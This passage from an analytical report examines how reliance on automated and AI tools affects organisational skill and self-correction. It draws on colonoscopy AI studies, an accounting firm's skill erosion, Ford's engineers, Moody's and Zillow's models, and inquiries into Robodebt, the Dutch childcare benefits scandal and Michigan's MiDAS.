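Pedersen and colleagues tested whether any effect lasts. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national quality registry uses this measure instead of the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory result.

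| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). The Danish trial used the same product and also divided doctors by experience at 1,000 colonoscopies, but found a significant gain only among the experienced doctors, so it remains unclear who benefits.

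Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' figure of 36.3% mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations rather than lasting improvement. Three doctors who had found polyps most often from the start did 41% of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last. Even if every doctor's detection rate had stayed the same, the group's rate would have risen to 35.8%. After adjustment, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

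For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points, a little less than the fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group and stated that this gave an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. By the standard formula, 688 examinations per phase give a single group only about a 50% chance, and an 80% chance would require nearly 1,400. The inexperienced group did 476 in the last phase, and three of its members contributed 25 or fewer each.

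The trial also doesn't repeat the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided examinations by doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Even if they are right, doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day would still be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the tool broke down.

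The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they paid the tool little attention. It did not improve their results, some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been averse to using it. The inexperienced doctors are a better test of whether using the tool weakens skills, since it clearly helped them. However, their last-phase examinations took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, and the practice they gained in between could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, which makes this less likely.

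Other studies are more favourable to AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The comparison involved only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

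Taken together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary loss of skill plausible and leave a permanent one without much support.

### Would anyone have noticed?

An endoscopist would probably not notice a fall like the Polish one in her own work. In 100 examinations she would find adenomas in about 22 patients instead of 28, and chance often produces a gap of that size. She would need about 740 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall statistically. She would also get no sign at the time that she had missed an adenoma. The patient goes home with a normal result, and if a cancer develops years later, another hospital may find it.

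A clinic could pool its doctors' results, but the pooled figure could hide the problem. Suppose a clinic starts with the Polish rate of 28.4% and uses AI in half its examinations. If the AI adds 12.5 points, as in Denmark, and unaided detection falls to 22.1%, the clinic's overall rate will be:

(40.9% + 22.1%) ÷ 2 = 31.5%

The clinic's managers would see an improvement of three points. With these figures, the overall rate rises as long as the clinic uses AI in more than a third of examinations, and patients as a whole benefit. Managers can see the loss of skill only if the clinic continues to do some examinations without AI and someone reports those results separately. A national registry like Norway's makes this easier because it links each examination to a doctor and a clinic.

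Slower learning in an emergency department is even harder to see. In the invented department, mortality falls from one row of the table to the next with or without the system. Its managers would have to compare their figures with an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Sundaresan and Guler needed a regression to do this.

A flatter curve also does not show which step of self-correction has weakened. Staff might notice fewer of their mistakes, or they might notice as many but seldom report the causes, like the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed. Researchers would need records of fault reports and repairs to distinguish these possibilities.

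Some organisations monitor how their staff respond to a tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a network of clinics in Kenya, introduced an assistant that gives a green, yellow or red response to a clinician's decisions. Penda's clinical leaders could see the assistant's inputs, its responses and the final patient notes for more than 8,000 uses a day. They coached individual clinicians and tracked the safety and helpfulness of the assistant's output.

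The main indicator at Penda was the "left in red" rate, or how often a red warning remains unresolved at the end of a visit. It can help identify clinicians who ignore correct warnings. But the rate also falls when clinicians give in to incorrect warnings, as experiments on automation bias have found people do. To find out whether staff still notice the assistant's mistakes, Penda would have to separately count the incorrect warnings that clinicians rightly left in red.

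## Case studies of firms that lost the knowledge behind their systems

A hospital that keeps using a tool may never learn what its staff could do without it. In 2015, a Northern European accounting firm replaced a program for reasons unrelated to anyone's skills, and learned what its staff could do without that program.

### An accounting task that the software did alone

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies. The researchers first set out to study how automation affects accountants' work in general. In their first interviews, in November 2016, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task their old software used to do. The researchers pursued this until 2020, in 25 interviews with 16 people, including two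 from the software's maker and one from the national association of accounting firms.

The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over the years. A company may spread this loss differently in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow it to deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years the accounts show €20,000 of depreciation and the tax returns show €43,750. Somebody has to record and track the €23,750 difference. If nobody does, the figures stop matching, and after several years it is hard to find out why.

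AccComp's accountants used to do much of this by hand. In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program, which the study calls FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. By all accounts it worked impeccably.

### From reliance to complacency to skill erosion

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened next as a set of causal loops. Accountants can lighten a burdensome task in two ways. They can practise until it becomes easy, which is slow, or they can hand it to software, which helps at once. Handing it over also started two vicious circles, one among the accountants and one among their managers:

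1. An accountant relies on software that is always right and becomes complacent, assuming that all is well without checking. She pays less attention to the task and her skill declines. The task would now be harder for her to do by hand, so she relies on the software even more.
2. The software saves time and prevents errors, so the firm does better. Its managers see no business reason to insist on training in a skill that nobody seems to need. The accountants then have even less reason to keep it up.

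At AccComp, the accountants no longer followed what the program did, kept up with tax law or checked reports before sending them, although they were legally responsible for those reports. They also had less routine contact with the tax office, which used to query their reports often because of errors or unclear entries. The program removed most of these problems, which was an improvement, but each query had also made an accountant work out what was wrong. When the office still asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the program suggested.

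AccComp had two safeguards that might have prevented the loss. The program could show the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this function even encouraged reliance, because people knew an explanation was there if they needed it. The firm had also appointed an expert user for the program, an accountant who attended outside training and taught the others. One of those accountants, called Amy in the study, recalled tuning out in these sessions because the software had already done the thinking. The firm encouraged the other accountants to take outside training but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew.

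### Removal and recovery

In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to move the firm onto a single accounting system. They did not realise how much FAMSyst did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The expert user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, a task FAMSyst had always done. Amy said the accountants "kind of didn't even know" that this needed doing. Her remark is better evidence of lost knowledge than their complaints about the extra work, since anybody would be slower with a spreadsheet.

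AccComp therefore failed at the first two steps of self-correction. Outsiders noticed the error, and the firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to trace it. One accountant said the authorities would otherwise have penalised the firm.

The accountants then relearned the task. They studied exported spreadsheets and old client files to reconstruct how FAMSyst had calculated its figures, and they read the program's manual and the tax rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases, had the accountants write manuals, and sent them on outside courses, this time making attendance compulsory. Managers told teams to try to solve problems themselves before turning to the team leader. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

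Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations wrongly expect abilities to return by themselves once they withdraw a system. AccComp's experience fits this argument, since its accountants were still relearning the task about two years later. But Frimpong bases the point on an earlier paper by Rinta-Kahila and others, so the argument adds little independent support.

Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. The researchers could not say when it happened, and nobody measured the accountants' skills before, during or after. Two of the accountants had joined around the time FAMSyst arrived, so they had never learned the finer points of the task. The case therefore combines forgetting with a failure to learn. The software did not drift and nobody had to retrain it, so the case does not test Gerlach and Lange's theory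 that each repair of a model leaves an organisation less able to make the next.

The study also does not compare the effort of relearning with the benefits of seven years of faster and more accurate reports, so AccComp may have benefited overall. It might have avoided most of the trouble by keeping FAMSyst, but would then have remained dependent on the supplier for knowledge its own accountants were supposed to have.

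### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford, a much larger company, gave a similar explanation for its problems in June 2026. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters that the carmaker had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that feeding its design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product. Ford had brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years.

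Ford's "gray beard" engineers train younger staff and have reprogrammed the AI tools. They also run compulsory weekly design reviews, where they look for potential part failures before a design reaches the factory. Ford still uses automation, including an AI system that checks hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line through more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*).

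Reports disagree about who the 350 engineers are. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* describes them as rehired. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI and then rehired 350. But TTNews reports that many were former employees and that others came from suppliers, and Ford's statement to Rogelberg refers to more than 350 people "hired". The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) contradicts its headline by reporting that Ford rehired, newly hired or promoted them.

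Most likely, 350 is the total and former employees make up a large part of it. None of these reports gives the number of former employees, so "rehired 350 engineers" is probably an exaggeration.

It is also unclear why the earlier engineers left. CBT News reports that Ford let them go before it could use their knowledge to train the AI, while Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reports only that many had left. The Next Web found Poon vague on the point and notes that Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. No executive says in the quoted statements that Ford dismissed engineers because software could do their work. If the engineers left in a general round of cuts, Ford would have lost their knowledge whatever software it used, although confidence in the software may have made the cuts look safer.

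### What the quality data can show

Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026 in one survey of vehicle problems. The survey, run by the market research company J.D. Power, asks owners about problems in the first 90 days of ownership. In 2026, Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles.

The recall figures look worse. The News Wheel's *7.4 Million Ford Vehicles Already Recalled in 2026* (2026) counts 153 Ford recalls in 2025, covering nearly 13 million vehicles. The number of recalls was more than double the previous record for any carmaker. By late June 2026, according to The Next Web, Ford had issued another 51, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Recalls were running about a third below the 2025 rate, but the number of vehicles was already close to the 2025 total. One software fault affecting trailer lights accounted for about 4.4 million of the vehicles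 recalled in 2026.

Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator" because they include cars designed years ago. This is partly right, since one of the 2026 recalls covers Ford Escapes from as far back as 2013. But the trailer fault also affects 2026 models, so Ford was still building vehicles with the fault after it began hiring the veterans.

Recall totals also include only the defects that somebody finds. The American road-safety regulator fined Ford in late 2024 for failing to comply with recall rules. Visconti reports in *Ford claims 2025 was a "great year" despite over 100 recall campaigns* that the settlement made Ford re-examine three years of recalls, which added to the 2025 total. Ford also said it had more than doubled its safety and technical teams to find faults faster. As with appeals in the benefits office, a higher count can mean an organisation has become better at finding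 its errors.

After finding a fault, a firm still has to repair it. The remedy for the trailer fault was a software update, but Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* that other Ford owners were waiting months for repairs in September 2026, largely because parts were scarce.

Ford changed several other things during the same period, so the veterans may not deserve all the credit for the improvement:

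- It created a 40-person software-quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests. A post reproduced by TTNews, apparently from someone at Ford, puts the largest improvement in the car's infotainment system, which these tests may have helped more than the hardware reviews did.
- It began taking apart an engine every day to look for faults. Motor1's *Ford Thinks It Has A Solution To Its Recall Problem* reports that the results are already visible in warranty data.
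- It took a hard line with suppliers of poor parts, as Conway (2026) describes in *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides*.

The original problem may have had other causes. Galhotra told reporters that the software, hardware, manufacturing and supply teams had often worked in isolation, so they caught defects late.

The executives' account is plausible, and more credible because it is somewhat embarrassing for them. But they gave it while celebrating a first-place finish, and in their reported statements they don't say when Ford introduced the automated systems or identify a defect that the systems missed and a veteran would have caught. Ford could test their account by having the veterans review some designs that its older tools had approved, without telling them which parts later failed.

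### Algorithmic inertia at Moody's

AccComp's staff lost their skills while its software stayed correct, whereas the software at the credit-rating agency Moody's went wrong even though staff kept working on it.

Moody's rates how likely investors are to lose money on a security. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many of the securities it rated were slices of large pools of American home loans. From 2003, an analyst entered the details of each loan into a model called M3. The model estimated the pool's losses and how much protection a slice needed to qualify for AAA, the highest rating. A committee then voted on the rating. In 2006, Moody's added a version for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit.

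In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser (2022) examine how Moody's kept changing its model yet failed to adapt. In *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, they call this algorithmic inertia, which occurs when an organisation uses a model to account for changes in its surroundings but fails to keep pace with them. The mortgage market was changing quickly. Subprime loans grew from $70 billion before 2000 to $520 billion in 2004, and the share of mortgages with little or no documentation rose from under 2% to 27%.

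| Change in the market | How Moody's dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Lenders asked for less proof of income | Went on assuming that lenders' new technology assessed risk more accurately |
| Borrowers learned to inflate their credit scores | Went on treating the score as the main predictor of default |
| Subprime lending grew rapidly | Adapted the existing model and estimated subprime losses from records of safer loans |
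| Low interest rates fuelled house prices | Simulated 1,250 economic futures, all based on past relationships |

The first two rows show what Omidvar and colleagues call buried assumptions, which remain in a model after the facts have changed. The third is superficial remodelling. The last is a problem with simulation. Its 1,250 scenarios may look thorough, but they left out the one that mattered, a large national fall in house prices, because national prices had been stable in the past.

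A further cause was the division of labour. Quantitative analysts built the model and committee members used it, and the manager responsible for these ratings said that few people understood how it worked. According to the version of the article that Warwick Business School republished, when a result looked wrong to committee members, they adjusted it by their own rules without trying to find out why the model had produced it. Like the nurses who borrowed linen from another ward, they fixed the immediate problem, and the people who could have changed the model learned little from these adjustments.

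In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities that were about a year old. By mid-2008 it had downgraded 83% of the mortgage slices it had rated AAA, according to Omidvar and colleagues.

The evidence is unusually good for a case study, because a public inquiry interviewed 19 current and former employees, many witnesses testified under oath, and internal emails survive. But it also supports a less innocent explanation than lost knowledge, which is that Moody's wanted more business in a growing market. Its chief credit officer testified that success may have led managers to make the system "more efficient, more profitable, cheaper". Another manager said that a senior committee never discussed falling lending standards, which he called "the elephant sitting on the table". In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay $864 million to settle government allegations that it had inflated ratings.

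If the committee members could see the problem, they failed to discuss it rather than to notice it, and a better model would not have made them discuss it. Inertia and unwillingness to hear bad news could both have contributed, but Omidvar and colleagues' study does not establish how much each did. It also does not show that a committee without a model would have done better.

### Zillow's faster failure

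Zillow, an American property website, started a business in 2018 that bought, renovated and resold homes, using an algorithm to estimate what each would sell for. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article explains that the model failed to adjust when the market became more volatile in 2021. In the last quarter of that year, Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on each home it sold. The article describes an $881 million "write-down", but the newspaper headline it cites gives that figure as the business's loss for 2021. By then Zillow had shut the business.

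A house-pricing model can do a lot of damage before anyone sees a result. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 houses a month and takes four months to resell each one. If prices start to fall, the firm will own about 4,000 houses it overpaid for before the first sells at a loss. Owners can make this worse, because those who know an offer is too high are the most likely to accept it.

Still, Zillow learned what each house was worth when it sold. These sales gave the company a reliable measure of its errors within months, and it acted on them, whereas Moody's waited years for borrowers to default. Zillow is therefore a better example of a costly prediction error than of an organisation that could no longer correct itself. The article does not report what Zillow's staff noticed or whether anyone warned the managers, so the cause of the delay remains unknown.

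### Cases chosen because something failed

A good case study can show the order of events and how one led to another. At AccComp, the accountants stopped checking while the software still worked, made an identifiable error after the software was gone, and improved when they had to practise. This sequence makes the explanation more convincing than a correlation between automation and errors would. One case is also enough to refute a general claim, such as that staff will keep their skills as long as the software provides explanations.

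Case studies cannot show how often firms lose the knowledge behind their systems. Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's as an "extreme case", and reporters wrote about Ford because it had a record number of recalls and a surprising explanation. Researchers who look only at failures can also mistake the cause. Suppose 1,000 firms automate a task, staff at 800 of them stop checking the results, and 5% of firms later have serious trouble, whether or not their staff check. A researcher who studies the 50 failures will find that staff had stopped checking in 40 of them, and may well blame complacency. But staff had also stopped checking at 760 of the 950 firms that had no trouble, so the share is 80% in both groups.

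The selection of cases can also hide losses. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by accident, and they note that firms are reluctant to tell outsiders about lost skills. A firm that never switches its software off, even for planned practice, may not know that it has lost any. Frimpong found a similar gap in the public record on Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring tool that was biased against women. Press reports explain why Amazon dropped the tool, but no independent account describes how three years of using it affected the recruiters' judgement.

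Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing firms that removed a system, whether or not trouble followed. The maker of FAMSyst, for example, presumably knows which customers have cancelled. Researchers could give the accountants at all those firms the same depreciation problem to find out whether AccComp was typical.

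## Inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Public inquiries can uncover ignored warnings that a company could keep private, because they can order officials to testify and hand over their emails. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated a largely automated scheme that demanded money from benefit recipients on evidence that could not show they owed it. The Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It traced individual warnings about the scheme, often to the official who failed to act on them.

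The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and the law bases their entitlement on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only each employer's total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was too high for the benefit paid, and the person did not supply better evidence, the system recorded a debt.

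Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. At $1,000 of income she would be entitled to only $200, so she seems to have received $400 too much each time:

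13 × $400 = $5,200

She actually owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be $520. The system would have got her case right if her employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to report the financial year.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many benefit recipients have irregular work. Officials had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it was accurate. In 2014, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but officials had evidence that the method was unreliable before anyone built the software.

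### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years. A mismatch used to be a reason to investigate, and Robodebt made it sufficient evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. This change came more than a year before the online system was in full use:

| Period | Work of staff | Evidence for a debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Checked about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer | Details from the recipient or employer |
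| From July 2015 | Handled cases manually while colleagues built the online system | Averaged tax data, if the recipient did not reply |
| From September 2016 | Took no part in most cases, as planned | Averaged tax data, if the recipient did not provide acceptable evidence |
| From February 2017 | Carried out a manual step before the system averaged someone's income | Averaged tax data, if the recipient did not provide acceptable evidence |

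After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files staff used to review in a year. Designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that the recipients no longer checked. Those who replied had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

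Human Services had reason to expect that most people would not reply, because about 60% of recipients had not responded in its 2015 trials. Officials drafted a briefing on the trials for the department's secretary, its most senior civil servant, but a manager decided not to send it. The Commission thought that either the secretary had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news.

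By 27 January 2017, the system had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because an unanswered letter could be counted as a success. People who never received the letter were included in the 80% as soon as the system averaged their income.

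### Warnings from staff and claimants

Staff raised concerns before the scheme began. In 2014, an assistant director in the compliance branch had reservations about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, grew worried in 2015, during the manual phase, because the new process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director and assistant director. In January 2017 the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied with her concerns, and the Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them.

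So Taylor's warning reached the top of the department. The Canberra Times reports that other public servants also told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. From early 2017 their union wrote to ministers and executives about the scheme but received little meaningful response.

Claimants found it harder to make themselves heard. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not point out what was wrong with it. Even so, by December 2016 many people were complaining and newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, and explained how averaging produced errors.

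Tudge fixed some of the practical problems that the council raised. According to the Attorney-General's Department, he did nothing about averaging or the rule that recipients had to disprove their debts. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this was single-loop learning, because he tried to make the scheme work better without asking whether it should exist. The government also attacked its critics in the media, and Tudge used information about individual benefit recipients to discourage complaints. The Commission called his use of this information an abuse of his power.

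By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. He still did not order a comprehensive review.

### Tribunal rulings that changed single cases

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled in one case that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Other rulings from 2016 and 2017 set aside debts calculated by averaging.

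Human Services did not appeal against the March ruling. It followed the tribunal's orders in individual cases but continued to average other people's income. Under an agreement between the departments, it should have referred rulings on significant legal questions to Social Services. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The result resembled an accountability sink, except that the people who heard about the error could have passed it on. The manager in charge of appeals sent a list of the relevant rulings to the department's chief lawyer, who knew about the March ruling by 18 May 2017. The chief lawyer admitted to the Commission that she had not set up a system for monitoring legal questions arising from tribunal rulings.

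### Legal advice that nobody followed

Lawyers warned the government repeatedly over five years:

| Date | Warning or request | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services kept the method but left it out of the proposal to Cabinet |
| January 2017 | The acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told officials to stop working on it, the Commission found |
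| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill but never had the draft completed or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a claimant who had gone to the Federal Court had good prospects | Human Services tried to end her case without a ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not prove a debt | The responsible minister received the advice five weeks later |

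The first warning, which could have prevented the scheme, came in February 2015, when the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the proposal was no longer said to need legislation.

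In early 2017 Social Services also obtained legal advice that suited it. One of its lawyers wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any legislation or case law. She had helped write the 2014 advice. The Commission concluded that a colleague had put pressure on her and that she most likely knew the new advice was wrong.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. The inquiry was a good opportunity to stop the scheme, because the Ombudsman was independent and asked directly about the legal basis for averaging.

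Social Services first sent him only the 2017 advice. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials sent it and told him that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to let people correct the tax data, but that opportunity had always been part of the plan. The Commission found that officials had deliberately misled him.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the system's technical problems but accepted that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission's overview notes that the Ombudsman's own judgement was partly at fault, because he accepted an unconvincing explanation. In 2019 he drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after the new secretary of Human Services told him that the legal position was not uncertain.

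Human Services also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies. The Commission concluded that Campbell decided the department should not receive it.

### How the scheme ended

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt, which allowed it to avoid a ruling. The Solicitor-General's advice then led the government to settle the second woman's case and accept a court declaration that averaged income did not establish her debt. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

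The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the scheme to save $4.772 billion, but the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million.

Most of the harm came after the problems were public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews in the first online version, and 681,292 and 247,459 in the next two. About 81% of the reviews therefore took place in versions introduced after criticism had begun.

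### Reforms and corruption findings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several ways to prevent such warnings from getting lost. It said that Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, should genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes. The agency should also give them better ways to comment openly, and managers should have a process for reviewing their comments and responding. The Commission also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs, that the agency bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings.

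The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists both recommendations on frontline staff as implemented and two on automated decisions as ongoing. One of these two is to consider a consistent legal framework that would give people a clear way to seek review and give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. The other is to consider giving an official body the power to audit automated decisions.

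The government counts 25 of Services Australia's 26 recommendations as implemented, with 11 of them before an independent body for final assurance, according to the Department of Social Services press release *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the Australian Council of Social Service criticises the government for not having carried out all of the Commission's recommendations by mid-2025. In March 2026, the independent politician Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of the government's automated decisions.

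The recommendations on staff probably cannot prevent another Robodebt on their own. Taylor could already contact a supervisor, a help desk, two directors and the secretary by email, but nobody had both a duty to answer her and the power to stop the averaging. Requiring managers to respond therefore matters more than adding another way to submit comments. Services Australia could test whether this requirement works by publishing how many staff reports of faulty rules it receives each year, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to a change.

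The Commission also referred six people to Australia's federal anti-corruption agency. In March 2026 the agency published its conclusions in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It concluded that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct of a serious nature:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to a Cabinet committee on the proposal that became Robodebt.
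- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 during his investigation.

The other four, including Campbell and Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct as defined by the law that governs the agency. The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions people made during the agency's investigation. The agency made no recommendations of its own because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

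These findings are narrower than the Royal Commission's, which held that Withnell had tried to mislead Cabinet itself. They also don't mean that the other four did nothing wrong. SBS reports that a separate disciplinary inquiry found Campbell had broken the public service's code of conduct 12 times. The inquiry described an intimidating senior leadership and a workplace where people often saw criticism as an obstacle to the government's policy.

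### Dutch families and the risk model

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax administration accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one factor in the score, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory.

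Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed a family's file did not learn why the model had given it a high score. They therefore could not tell the model's designers when a reason was bad. An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" may also keep looking until she finds something wrong, such as a missing receipt.

A legal rule, not the model, determined the consequences of a missing receipt. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration usually reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost.

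The tax administration came to suspect some families without using the model. In 2014, after fraud investigators became suspicious of a childminding agency, the administration stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the agency. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, examined the case and warned in an internal memo in March 2017 that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo did not become public until 2020. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation in August 2017. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

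### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The agency also cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, according to press reports.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When these did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once they had found work. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute, plus interest. Claimants alleged in court that MiDAS also spread their earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did with annual pay.

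Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the normal deadline for an appeal had passed. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued in federal court.

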